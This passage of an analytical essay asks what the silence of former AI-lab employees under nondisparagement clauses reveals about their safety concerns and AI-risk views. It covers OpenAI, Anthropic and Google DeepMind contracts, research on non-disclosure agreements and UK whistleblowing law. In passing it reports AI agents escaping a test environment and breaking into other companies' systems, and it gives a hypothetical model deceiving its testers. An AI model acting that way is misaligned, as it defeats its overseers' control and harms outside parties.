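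There is one reasonable argument for raising the estimate that a silent leaver was worried. A nondisparagement clause does not forbid praise, so a leaver who says nothing has chosen not to praise the lab. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility for job seekers. A shrewd applicant who finds little praise of a firm and no criticism might infer that the firm is using a gag clause to hide poor conditions. For AI labs the inference is sound but weak, because people omit thanks for many reasons. Suppose that 30% of contented leavers and 20% of worried ones would publicly thank their old employer. One leaver's failure to do so then favours the hypothesis that she was worried by 0.8 to 0.7, or about 1.1 to 1. The absence of praise is stronger evidence when the leaver was prominent and people expected a statement, as when Jan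 Leike wrote only that he had resigned.

Evidence from ordinary companies also suggests that silence under gag clauses can cover both good and bad employers. In the late 2010s, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped firms from using these clauses to conceal unlawful workplace conduct. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, used these laws as a natural experiment. They compared how reviews by current and former employees on the employer-rating site Glassdoor changed in industries where non-disclosure agreements were common and in industries where they were rarer. They then compared the difference between those industries with the same difference in states that had not changed their laws.

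Once the laws took effect, average ratings fell by about 5% in an industry with typical use of the agreements. The complaints section of reviews grew about 8% longer, and mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%. Reviewers became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which is consistent with less fear of retaliation. Sockin and colleagues interpret this as people reporting bad experiences they would once have kept to themselves, rather than as workplaces getting worse.

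So the agreements had been hiding negative views at some firms more than at others. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), which summarises the published study, ratings fell by about 6%, and the fall was concentrated among firms that already had low ratings, which widened the gap between better and worse employers. While the restrictions were in force, firms with bad practices had been able to "pool" their reputations with those of better firms, as Sockin and colleagues put it, and applicants had trouble telling them apart. Someone who assumed that every workforce under these agreements was secretly unhappy would have been wrong about many of the firms.

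The 6% can't be used to estimate what AI labs were concealing, because the laws covered unlawful conduct and taking too many risks with AI may be legal. Glassdoor also lets people post anonymously, so reviewers had less to fear from a gag clause than a well-known researcher writing under her own name. News coverage is a closer comparison. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements, the affected firms received more coverage than others and the articles became significantly more negative. The increase came mostly from stories about legal problems and social responsibility, and from large, well-known firms. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles, which suggests that investors had not fully allowed for what employees were withholding.

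### What the clause says about the company

A reader who has returned to her starting point still has to interpret the clause itself. A company that asks people never to criticise it may expect criticism, but the clause is evidence for H only if it is more likely at a lab where serious safety criticisms are common than at one where they are not.

Most gag clauses are probably only weak evidence that a firm has something to hide. deHaan and colleagues cite surveys in which 88% of American firms used non-disclosure agreements for at least some employees. Suppose that half of all firms have something to hide and that all of those firms use such agreements. To reach 88% overall, 76% of the other firms must use them too, so a firm with something to hide would be only about 1.3 times as likely to use them as a firm without. deHaan and colleagues also explain why a decent employer would use gag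 clauses too. A firm that gives them up suffers the full harm of any negative comments and still can't credibly prove that its workplace is good.

That survey figure covers confidentiality terms as well as promises not to criticise, but such promises were also common when people left. A month before the OpenAI story broke, the attorney Christine Shen (2024) wrote in *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* that non-disparagement clauses had been standard in separation agreements "for years". She was arguing against the practice, so she had no motive to make it sound harmless. The secrecy can also have an ordinary explanation. A company that pays one departing employee three months' salary would rather the next one didn't find out, so its lawyer can make the whole agreement confidential, including the promise not to criticise. Anthropic's severance terms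 look much like this. They are a poor choice for a company that asks the public to trust it on safety, but they are only slight evidence that its staff had serious criticisms to make.

OpenAI's threat to vested equity is harder to attribute to a template, since the employment lawyer Vox consulted thought it unusual. But according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had been asking departing staff for lifelong promises not to criticise it since at least 2017, when it was a small nonprofit, and its chief strategy officer dated the equity provision to 2019. Both terms came years before the 2024 departures, so OpenAI cannot have written them to suppress complaints about those events, though it could have kept them for that purpose.

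How OpenAI treated employees who hesitated to sign is better evidence of its intentions than the wording of the non-disparagement clause, because the treatment was deliberate. If OpenAI had copied the clause without thinking and did not care about it, it could have removed it when a departing employee's lawyer objected. Instead, it held people to short deadlines and reminded them of their equity. But the same document also waived the employee's right to sue, and any company would push employees to sign such a waiver. The pressure therefore shows that OpenAI badly wanted the document signed, but not which part it cared about most.

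If a lab where safety criticisms are common were twice as likely as other labs to use such tactics, which is a generous assumption, a reader at even odds would move to 2 to 1 in favour of H, or 67%. The true figure may well be lower, because a company that feared complaints about its management or pay would have had the same motive. The episode shows more clearly that OpenAI would pressure people to control what the public heard about it, which gave readers reason to trust the company's own statements less.

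A reader who makes this adjustment should make it only once. The company adopted one policy, so each person's signature is not separate evidence of the company's motives.

### Whose silence lost its value?

The disclosures affected some silences more than others. If people who signed an effective clause never speak, only the silence of those who were free to talk is evidence, and the odds depend on how many of them there were. With q still at 0.1, if nobody speaks, the odds against H are 1.7 to 1 when five of fifty leavers were free to talk and 8.2 to 1 when twenty were.

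Most of the correction applies to people who left OpenAI with vested equity between 2019 and May 2024. The company required a release from all of them, so g for this group should be near 1. It was slightly below 1 because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger also turned out not to be bound, either because they declined or because OpenAI never offered them the agreement.

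Some who did sign the non-disparagement clause took it more lightly than its wording suggests. Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had assumed the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI might take back her equity, and as far as she could recall, fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. But she thought that having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. Her silence on a subject was therefore better evidence of her views than the silence of someone who feared losing money, but outsiders had to discount both because they could not tell who had that fear.

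People who left while OpenAI was still a nonprofit had no equity to lose, but OpenAI had asked them to make the same promise, and some took it very seriously. One of them, who had worked there in 2017, said in the same discussion that when OpenAI released him, he wanted to acknowledge it publicly but noticed that he was apparently still forbidden to mention that the clause had ever existed. He said nothing until he had written to the company and received permission. Since people this scrupulous would stay quiet without a financial threat, readers should discount this group's silence almost as heavily as that of the equity holders. In most cases readers could have inferred little from it anyway, because someone who left in 2017 or 2018 could say nothing first-hand about how OpenAI was handling safety in 2023.

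The disclosures should least change how we read the silence of people who left before any of their equity vested, which at OpenAI meant within a year of their grant, because the company had no vested equity to cancel. One such person reported never having had vested equity in OpenAI or been under a nondisparagement agreement with it. If everyone in this group was equally free to speak, the disclosures don't change what their silence means. It was always weak evidence, since most had seen only a few months of the company's work.

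Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI researcher who says he did not sign the agreement, publicly criticised Altman during the boardroom crisis of November 2023. One would expect this from somebody free to talk, but it is a single case, and people remember it because he spoke.

Anthropic's former staff are in a different position because the company attached its clause to severance pay, which many people who leave a company don't receive. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he left in mid-2022 after six months, with no equity at stake, and signed in return for a cash payment. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and he had not seriously considered turning the money down.

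His silence before the release provided no evidence, but other leavers may have been entirely free to speak. Suppose that fifteen of fifty people took severance and thirty-five did not. If all fifty stay silent, the silence of the thirty-five still gives odds of about 40 to 1 against H. A clause that certainly covers fifteen of the fifty therefore weakens the evidence less than a one-in-ten chance of a clause that covers everybody, which left odds of only 9.6 to 1. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to Anthropic, because companies tend to pay severance to people they have asked to leave, who are more likely than most to have something critical to say. Nobody outside the company knows how many people signed.

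Current staff had not signed exit papers, so the disclosures give little direct reason to reinterpret their silence, which was already weak evidence because they had jobs to lose. But the exit terms do seem to have affected them indirectly. Many current employees did not know about the terms, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, so they too could have misread the silence of colleagues who had left. An engineer who saw several safety researchers leave without complaint might reasonably have concluded that nothing much was wrong. An outsider reassured by that engineer's calm would have been relying indirectly on the former researchers' silence.

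### What people inferred before May 2024

There are few written examples from before the disclosures of commentators treating the silence of OpenAI's former staff as a sign that all was well. This is only weak evidence that few people saw it that way, because people who feel reassured seldom publish an essay to say so. The reassurance may have been mostly a background assumption. Those who did write about the silence were often suspicious of it. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned, onlookers wondered whether OpenAI had forced them out or whether they were protesting against "some secret and dangerous new OpenAI project", in the words of a Vox passage that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes. Those onlookers were closer to the opposite error of treating silence as evidence of alarm.

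The most likely source of false comfort was a letter from OpenAI staff, rather than their silence. On 17 November 2023 the company's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days almost all the employees had signed the letter, which attacked the board's competence and threatened a mass resignation unless he came back. The Good Morning America report *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave the count on 21 November as at least 725 of about 770 employees, or 94%. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* had put it above 95% the previous afternoon. A reader could easily have concluded that people who wanted Altman back so badly were not very worried about how he was handling safety.

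Few seem to have drawn that conclusion in print at the time. In The Guardian's report on the letter, the reassurance about safety came from Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, who denied that safety concerns had led to Altman's departure. In a LessWrong thread, *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, one commenter took the letter as bad news because, in the commenter's view, the signers had come out against OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles that the board member Helen Toner had cited. The commenter compared the letter to the Anticharter of communist Czechoslovakia, which people signed for fear of losing their jobs.

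The letter does not support that conclusion any better than the comforting one, because it was about who should run the company. An employee with serious safety concerns could have signed because she thought the board had acted foolishly, because she did not want the company and her equity to collapse, or because her colleagues would notice if her name was missing. Sutskever had taken part in the board's decision to dismiss Altman, but a few days later he signed the letter demanding Altman's return and said he regretted his role. Kokotajlo, who still worked at OpenAI then, told Fortune (2024) that his concerns about its changing culture had begun before the crisis, so at least one employee was worried at the time, regardless of the percentages.

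Each signature reveals little about whether the signer was worried. As a rough illustration, if 95% of unworried staff and 80% of worried staff would have signed, one person's signature favours "not worried" by about 1.2 to 1. Multiplying that ratio hundreds of times would produce overwhelming odds, but it would treat the signatures as independent, the same mistake the outsider made with her fifty leavers. The signers worked at the same company during the same frantic weekend, had the same money at risk, and could see one another signing.

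Before the 2024 disclosures, some onlookers were already considering employees' financial interests when they read their public statements. On 21 November 2023 an OpenAI employee, Voss (2023), posted in support of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. One person replied that it was great to hear about her positive experience. Another replied that the value of her profit participation units obviously mattered, and that no OpenAI employee would want to see it cut. The second person was ungenerous to Voss, who may have meant every word, but was right that equity could affect what staff said in public. This was six months before anyone outside the company knew that it used equity to obtain promises of silence.

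Readers who found the silence of former staff reassuring because they ruled out a gag clause had ignored a good deal of public information. The 2021 Financial Times column *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* warned that companies were using non-disclosure agreements to "weave a web of silence". A 2022 working paper by Sockin and colleagues reported that such agreements covered 57% of American workers, and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. Anyone who looked into this would have expected former lab staff to be under some restriction.

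But they would have expected an ordinary confidentiality agreement or perhaps a severance deal, and neither would silence everybody. Almost nobody outside OpenAI had grounds to suspect that every leaver with vested equity was required to make a lifelong promise whose terms kept it secret. A careful reader in April 2024 might have put the chance of such a promise at 5% or 10%. If q was 0.1, fifty silent leavers would then have justified odds against H of between 18 to 1 and 10 to 1.

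That reader would have been wrong about the contracts without having reasoned badly. Readers who became more confident with each silent departure did reason badly. By 2024 OpenAI was one of the most argued-about companies in the world and had hundreds of former employees. Even if most of them had thought well of it, a few could have been expected to complain in public.

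## If nobody reports a gag clause, can observers assume there is none?

An outsider who finds silence reassuring usually relies on a second argument from silence. If asked how she knows that a lab's former staff are free to talk, she may answer that nobody has ever mentioned a gag clause there. Most of her confidence depends on that answer. In the example of fifty silent leavers, the odds against serious safety criticisms being common were 194 to 1 if a shared gag clause was ruled out, but only 2 to 1 if there was an even chance of one.

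In an online discussion of OpenAI's exit terms in May 2024, one commenter asked whether there was any evidence that Anthropic or Google DeepMind definitely did not use nondisparagement agreements, since everyone could then concentrate on former OpenAI staff. This was a better question than whether anyone had heard of such agreements, because Anthropic was using them by default at the time and at least one Google DeepMind researcher signed one that year, but neither fact was public.

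### Why nobody reports a concealed clause

We hear about a gag clause only if someone who knows of it is willing to mention it and can reach an audience. When the clause is secret, nearly everyone who knows of it has promised not to mention it.

At OpenAI, everyone who signed the exit papers had promised to keep the terms confidential, and many current staff had never seen them. The remaining people who could have reported the terms were the executives and lawyers who ran the system, who had no wish to publicise it, and the few people who refused to sign. Those who refused had made no promise about the exit terms, but their older confidentiality agreement covered "contract provisions", so a cautious person might have kept quiet too.

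Asking former employees whether they signed a gag clause provides limited evidence. Those who are free to talk can say so, but those who signed a clause they must keep secret can only decline to answer. An outsider could ask everyone who ever left a lab and never hear a yes, whether or not the clause existed. It is more useful to count the people who clearly answer no.

The known cases show roughly how slowly these clauses come to light. OpenAI used its clause from about 2017 until 2024, Anthropic from mid-2022 or earlier until June 2024, and Google DeepMind from 2024 or earlier until October 2026, when two former employees made it public. Three disclosures in about eleven combined years of use imply roughly a one-in-four chance of disclosure in any year. An observer who initially thought a clause 50% likely, and then heard of none for a year, should still think it about 43% likely. At that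 probability, the silence of fifty leavers favours the comforting conclusion by only 2.3 to 1.

One in four is probably too high, because the count leaves out any clauses that are still secret. Anthropic's terms also became public within weeks of OpenAI's, when people had begun to ask. A year without reports is therefore even weaker evidence that no clause exists if nobody was asking that year.

### Clauses that signers have forgotten

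A clause that isn't secret can also go unreported, because the people bound by it may not know about it. People joining a company sign a stack of documents while thinking about the new job, and have little reason to reread them. A commenter in the forum thread *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees* notes that the law presumes people have read and understood what they sign, even if the contract is too long for that to be realistic. An engineer can therefore be bound for years by a promise she doesn't know she made, and if an outsider asked, she would deny it in good faith.

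Something like this seems to have happened at Google DeepMind. On 21 October 2026 the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had just resigned after three years because of Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that she spoke despite restrictions in her contract. She understood the contract to forbid her from criticising Google for the rest of her life.

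Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier in October over the same military work, posted the text of the clause on X that day. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, it came from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and that it made no exception for legally protected whistleblowing. He also said that he had raised this in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September and that nothing had changed. The document's title may help explain why others missed the clause, since people expect a confidentiality agreement to cover trade secrets and may not think to check it for a lifelong ban on criticism.

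Liguori's interview prompted current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same clause. The Washington Post reported on 3 November that dozens of them had discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". The Post had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* notes that the ban in that contract had no end date. Channel 24's *Працівники Google кажуть, що їм заборонили розповідати правду про ШІ* adds that many staff had accepted the clause as a condition of employment. This evidence establishes that the clause existed in some British contracts, but it doesn't show how many.

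None of these accounts mentions a duty to keep the clause secret. Concluding that there was none is itself an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, because Kirsch had the text, was looking for faults in it, and would probably have pointed out a secrecy term. If there was no such duty, Google DeepMind staff could have told the public about the clause at any time. Yet it attracted no public attention for almost two years or more after Kirsch signed, during a period when the OpenAI affair had made people interested in every lab's contracts.

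A former employee's public criticism does not prove that a company has no gag clause. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 and publicly attacked the company the following month. He criticises Google's leaders by name in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. A reader could reasonably have inferred that Google lets former employees say what they like, but a critic may have no clause in his contract, may not know that he has one, or may have decided to break it, as Liguori did. Turner's criticism shows only that Google has not silenced everyone, which was also true of OpenAI.

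A forgotten clause weakens the original argument about staff opinion less than a concealed one does. It can't have kept people quiet if they didn't know it was there, so the silence of those Google DeepMind staff before October 2026 can be read much as it was at the time. The disclosures at OpenAI, by contrast, led readers to discount the past silence of former staff. The Google DeepMind staff's silence since October 2026 is harder to interpret, because they now know what they signed.

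### What Google's assurances leave in place

Google responded quickly. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses". In the longer statement that NDTV published, the spokesperson also said Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and responsibility.

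Neither statement changes contracts that staff have already signed. Those contracts still contain the lifetime ban, and Google did not say whether it would amend them. A promise not to enforce a term is weaker than deleting it, since later managers might not feel bound by the promise. A former employee who had relied on it might be able to hold Google to it in court, but most people would rather not have to try. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that this uncertainty is why staff want Google to remove the language.

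The assurances also do little to free current staff to speak. The executive's promise covers people who leave, and the new terms lift only the restriction that continues after employment ends, so someone who joins Google DeepMind under them still can't disparage the company while working there. A restriction during employment is much more ordinary than one that continues afterward, and few employers would tolerate public attacks from their own staff anyway. But because of it, observers should still treat silence from inside the company as weak evidence.

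### What section 43J protects

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would stop the worker from making a "protected disclosure", the Act's name for whistleblowing that qualifies for legal protection. The section applies whether or not the contract mentions it. Kirsch's clause contained no exception for protected disclosures, so someone who read only the contract would not have learned that it could not lawfully stop him from making one.

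The disclosure must convey information, and the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed failures, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health or safety. A reasonable belief can qualify even if it is wrong. The Act makes it easiest to go to the employer and fairly easy to go to an official regulator. To go to the press, the worker must usually meet further conditions. She must not be acting for personal gain, going public must be reasonable in the circumstances, and as a rule she must either have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if she did.

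Much of what outsiders want to hear from lab staff falls outside these limits. An engineer who reveals that her lab skipped a safety test required by law is probably protected. If she writes that the lab is racing ahead recklessly, or that its military contracts are shameful, she is giving an opinion about decisions that may be legal, and section 43J probably leaves the ban on that opinion in force. Liguori's remark that Google's military work made her "ashamed to work at Google" looks like this kind of opinion, though other things she said might qualify for protection.

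Warnings about AI catastrophe are a harder case. A catastrophe would clearly endanger health and safety, but the Act covers dangers that have arisen, are arising or are "likely" to arise. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might struggle to persuade a tribunal that it is likely, even though most people would want to hear from her. She would have a stronger case if she reported a specific present failure, such as a lab ignoring its own evidence that a product helps people make weapons.

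Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ* notes that no court has ruled on the Google DeepMind clause. It also cites Acas, the British public body that advises on workplace disputes, which tells employers they may not use a non-disclosure agreement to prevent legally protected whistleblowing. One of the employees who spoke to the Post doubted that Google could enforce the ban but thought it would still intimidate colleagues.

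If British staff know the law, section 43J makes their silence about crimes and immediate dangers somewhat better evidence than their silence about whether the company is reckless. It does not help observers interpret the silence of colleagues in California, who work under different law. It also does not reveal gag clauses, because a partly void term stays in the contract with its wording unchanged.

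### Estimating the chance of a clause at a particular lab

Because a lack of reports reveals so little, an observer has to estimate the chance of a gag clause from other evidence. General surveys are a poor starting point. They find that 88% of American firms and 57% of American workers have some kind of non-disclosure agreement. These figures show that nearly everyone at a lab will have signed something, but not how many have promised never to disparage the lab.

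The kind of document a person signed is a better guide. Nondisparagement clauses have long been standard in American separation agreements, so without evidence to the contrary, a person who accepted severance pay from a large American company has probably signed one. The clauses seem to be less routine in employment contracts signed on joining, so people can easily check the wrong document. When the claim about Anthropic surfaced in 2024, a full-time employee replied that they had read their contract carefully before signing and again that week, and were pretty sure it contained no such clause. The employee was probably right, but the claim could still be true, because Anthropic had put most of its clauses in severance agreements that a current employee would not have seen.

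Contracts also vary by country, because companies write them to suit local law. Anthropic included nondisparagement terms in some employment contracts outside the United States, and the Google DeepMind clause came to light in Britain. Noncompete clauses show the same division. Google DeepMind has used them to keep some British staff from joining a rival for up to a year, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*, while California, where most of the leading labs are based, generally refuses to enforce them. The absence of a gag clause in a San Francisco contract is therefore weak evidence about a contract in London.

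Which terms apply to an employee depends on when she left if the clause is in exit papers, and on when she was hired if it is in the employment contract. A person who resigned from OpenAI in 2025 should have received the revised exit papers, whatever the company was using when she joined. A researcher who joined Google DeepMind in London in 2024 and leaves in 2030 may still have the old ban in her contract, even though colleagues hired in 2027 do not.

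A contract is much stronger evidence than any of these general considerations. Companies work from templates, so a single published agreement, such as the OpenAI exit papers or the clause that Kirsch posted, is a good guide to what others in the same country signed at about the same time. It is less reliable for senior people, who can negotiate their own terms.

Explicit statements by former staff are also valuable if the speaker is likely to have checked. One former OpenAI employee quoted in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reported never having been under any nondisparagement agreement, and mentioned a "way more normal and time-bounded nonsolicit clause with Alphabet", Google's parent company. Taken literally, the statement covers Alphabet as well as OpenAI, which suggests that Google's ban did not extend to everyone. The former employee is less likely to have made a careless mistake,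 having distinguished between two kinds of restriction. If a Google DeepMind employee had said the same from memory in September 2026, they might have been wrong.

How an observer collects former employees' statements that they are free to talk affects what she can infer from them. If fifteen out of three hundred volunteer that they are free, she learns almost nothing about the other 285, because anyone who had signed a concealed clause would not have volunteered. If she instead picks ten former employees at random and all ten say they have checked and are free, that is strong evidence against a widespread clause. If half of all former employees had signed one and nobody lied, the chance that all ten would say they were free would be about one in a thousand.

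The labs' own statements come last because they describe policy, and a contract can differ from it. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in mid-2024 that they were removing nondisparagement terms from their standard agreements. Both promised not to enforce the old terms, but OpenAI made an exception where the promise was mutual, and Anthropic covered only people who raised safety concerns. Both statements are now more than two years old, so a careful reader would also want to see a recent contract. Google's statements are the most recent, but Google promised existing staff the least, because the lifetime ban stays in their contracts.

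Meta has gone further than any of these companies in enforcing a clause. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting her critical memoir under a nondisparagement term in her 2017 severance agreement. Her case had nothing to do with AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers could reasonably conclude that the company is willing to enforce such terms. So at least four of the five American companies people usually name as leading AI developers have used nondisparagement terms with some of their staff. The fifth is Elon Musk's xAI, and an observer who hasn't seen its contracts should not assume it is the exception.

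That record makes it likely that some people at any given lab have signed such a clause. It is less likely that everyone who left has signed one, which would have to be true for the clause to explain all their silences. If an observer hasn't seen a lab's contracts, one in four seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that everyone who left signed. The estimate should be higher if the lab has a history of pressing people to sign, and lower if randomly chosen former staff say they are free to speak. Even at one in four, the silence of former staff can't favour the comforting conclusion by more than 4 to 1, no matter how many of them are silent.

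## Does silence about an employer reveal a view on AI risk?

People's opinions of their employer are often weak evidence of their risk views, meaning their beliefs about how likely AI is to cause catastrophic harm. Staff at a lab may think AI is very dangerous even if no gag clause binds them and none of them has ever criticised the lab.

### What the gag clauses leave people free to say

A lab employee can keep quiet about her opinion of the lab, facts she has learned at work, or her view of AI risk. The two main kinds of gag clause cover these subjects differently.

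| What she might say | Confidentiality agreement | Nondisparagement clause |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism: "Our published safety policy is too weak." | Allows it | Forbids it |
| Inside fact: "Our next model deceived its testers." | Forbids it | Probably forbids it, since it makes the lab look bad |
| Risk view: "AI could kill everyone." | Allows it | Usually allows it |

An employee can warn that AI could kill everyone without naming a company or accusing anyone of misconduct. Andreas Kirsch gave almost exactly this warning while bound by one of the strictest clauses now public, a promise never to criticise Google. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes him as writing on 11 September 2026, when he still worked at Google DeepMind, that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". He probably didn't breach the clause, because he blamed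 the technology and not his employer.

Lab executives had been saying similar things for years. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. According to Time, it said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI was still making departing staff promise never to criticise it, but it could hardly have argued that a former employee harmed its reputation by agreeing with its chief executive about the risk.

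A gag clause can discourage people from stating views on risk that it doesn't forbid. A former employee who says on a podcast that AI might kill everyone should expect the host to ask whether her old lab is making that more likely. If her gag clause also bars her from disclosing that it exists, she can't say yes or explain why she won't answer, so she may turn down the invitation. A confidentiality agreement can also stop her from describing the unreleased model that convinced her of the danger. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* describes a 2024 letter in which current and former staff of both companies complained about such agreements.

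### Fearing AI and supporting the lab

Since risk views and opinions of a lab can vary separately, there are four combinations.

| | Approves of the lab | Disapproves of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks catastrophe fairly likely | "AI may kill us, and this lab gives us the best chance." | "AI may kill us, and this lab is making it more likely." |
| Thinks catastrophe very unlikely | "The fears are overblown, and our products are useful." | "The fears are overblown, but the lab misleads people about jobs." |

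Two Anthropic researchers showed in September 2026 that people with similar fears about AI can disagree about their lab. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure on them, but did not call it fake.

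Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, replied publicly within a day. He wrote that Coxon was correct that people at the labs believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger therefore belongs in the top left of the table and Coxon in the top right. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated resignations or mass statements from the labs since 2023, and cited Hubinger's public support as one thing that set Coxon's apart.

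Someone can work for an AI company while believing that its product might kill everyone. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers at the labs see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. For example, a researcher might think the chance of catastrophe is 20% if her lab is the first to build superintelligence and 30% if a less careful rival is. If she is sure that one of them will build it, she will think her lab reduces the danger by ten percentage points. She could therefore think it would be wrong to leave, despite the risk she sees in her own project. She may also believe that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models, or that her replacement would care less than she does.

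Her argument depends on what would happen without her lab. A colleague might agree that the risk is 20% but think the lab makes its rivals hurry. He might believe that without it, the field would move slowly enough to bring the risk down to 15%, so the lab adds five percentage points. Nobody can run an experiment to settle which of them is right.

Coxon was suspicious of the argument for staying. In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and Mint reports that he thought even a temporary pause in improving the models might be necessary.

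People can also criticise a lab for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after writing in an internal farewell message that its economic research team was acting like the company's propaganda arm. We can't infer from his complaint whether he expects AI to kill anyone. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand staff publicly urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still sign that letter.

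### What an absence of criticism can show

A rough example shows how little an absence of criticism reveals about views on risk. Suppose that half of a lab's staff think catastrophe fairly likely, and that 20% of these worried staff disapprove of the lab, compared with 10% of their colleagues. If half of those who disapprove say so in public, 90% of the worried staff and 95% of the others have not publicly criticised the lab. If we know only that a particular employee is among those who haven't, the chance that she is worried falls from 50% to about 49%.

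If a gag clause kept everybody quiet, that chance would return to 50%. The clause could hide a good deal about what staff think of the lab, but it would hide almost nothing about their views on risk, because an absence of criticism was barely evidence of those views even without the clause.

The result depends on how strongly worry about AI correlates with disapproval of the lab. If 80% of the worried staff disapproved, an employee's failure to criticise would lower the chance that she was worried to 39%. Anyone who infers from an employee's silence that she sees little risk is assuming a strong correlation like this. That assumption may hold for some specific events. If a lab had released a model that its own tests showed would help people build weapons, for example, most of the staff who knew and were worried would presumably object. If they were free to talk, their silence would be evidence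 that the lab had not released such a model. It would still be weak evidence of whether they expect AI to go badly in ten years' time.

Silence from many former employees is better evidence about their view of the lab than about their view of AI risk. If fifty former employees are all free to talk and none criticises the lab, that is good evidence that few of them strongly disapprove of it. But we would expect the same result whether they all thought AI was safe or all thought it was very dangerous and their old lab was the best hope.

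### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

What staff have said about risk is better evidence of their views than their silence about an employer. On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter in full. The employees warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI systems do much of the research themselves.

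Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly describes the letter as a request for help building tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The news outlet KEYT later described it as urging the government to regulate the technology and slow its pace, a much stronger demand.

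People with different views on risk could therefore sign it. Seventy of the first signers left public comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir copied on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought attempts to pace AI could do more harm than good if done carelessly, and signed because he wanted any such attempt to be well planned.

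The signers also differed about their employers. Swante Scholz wrote that he worried his employer, Google, was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, and so did Coxon, who six weeks later accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

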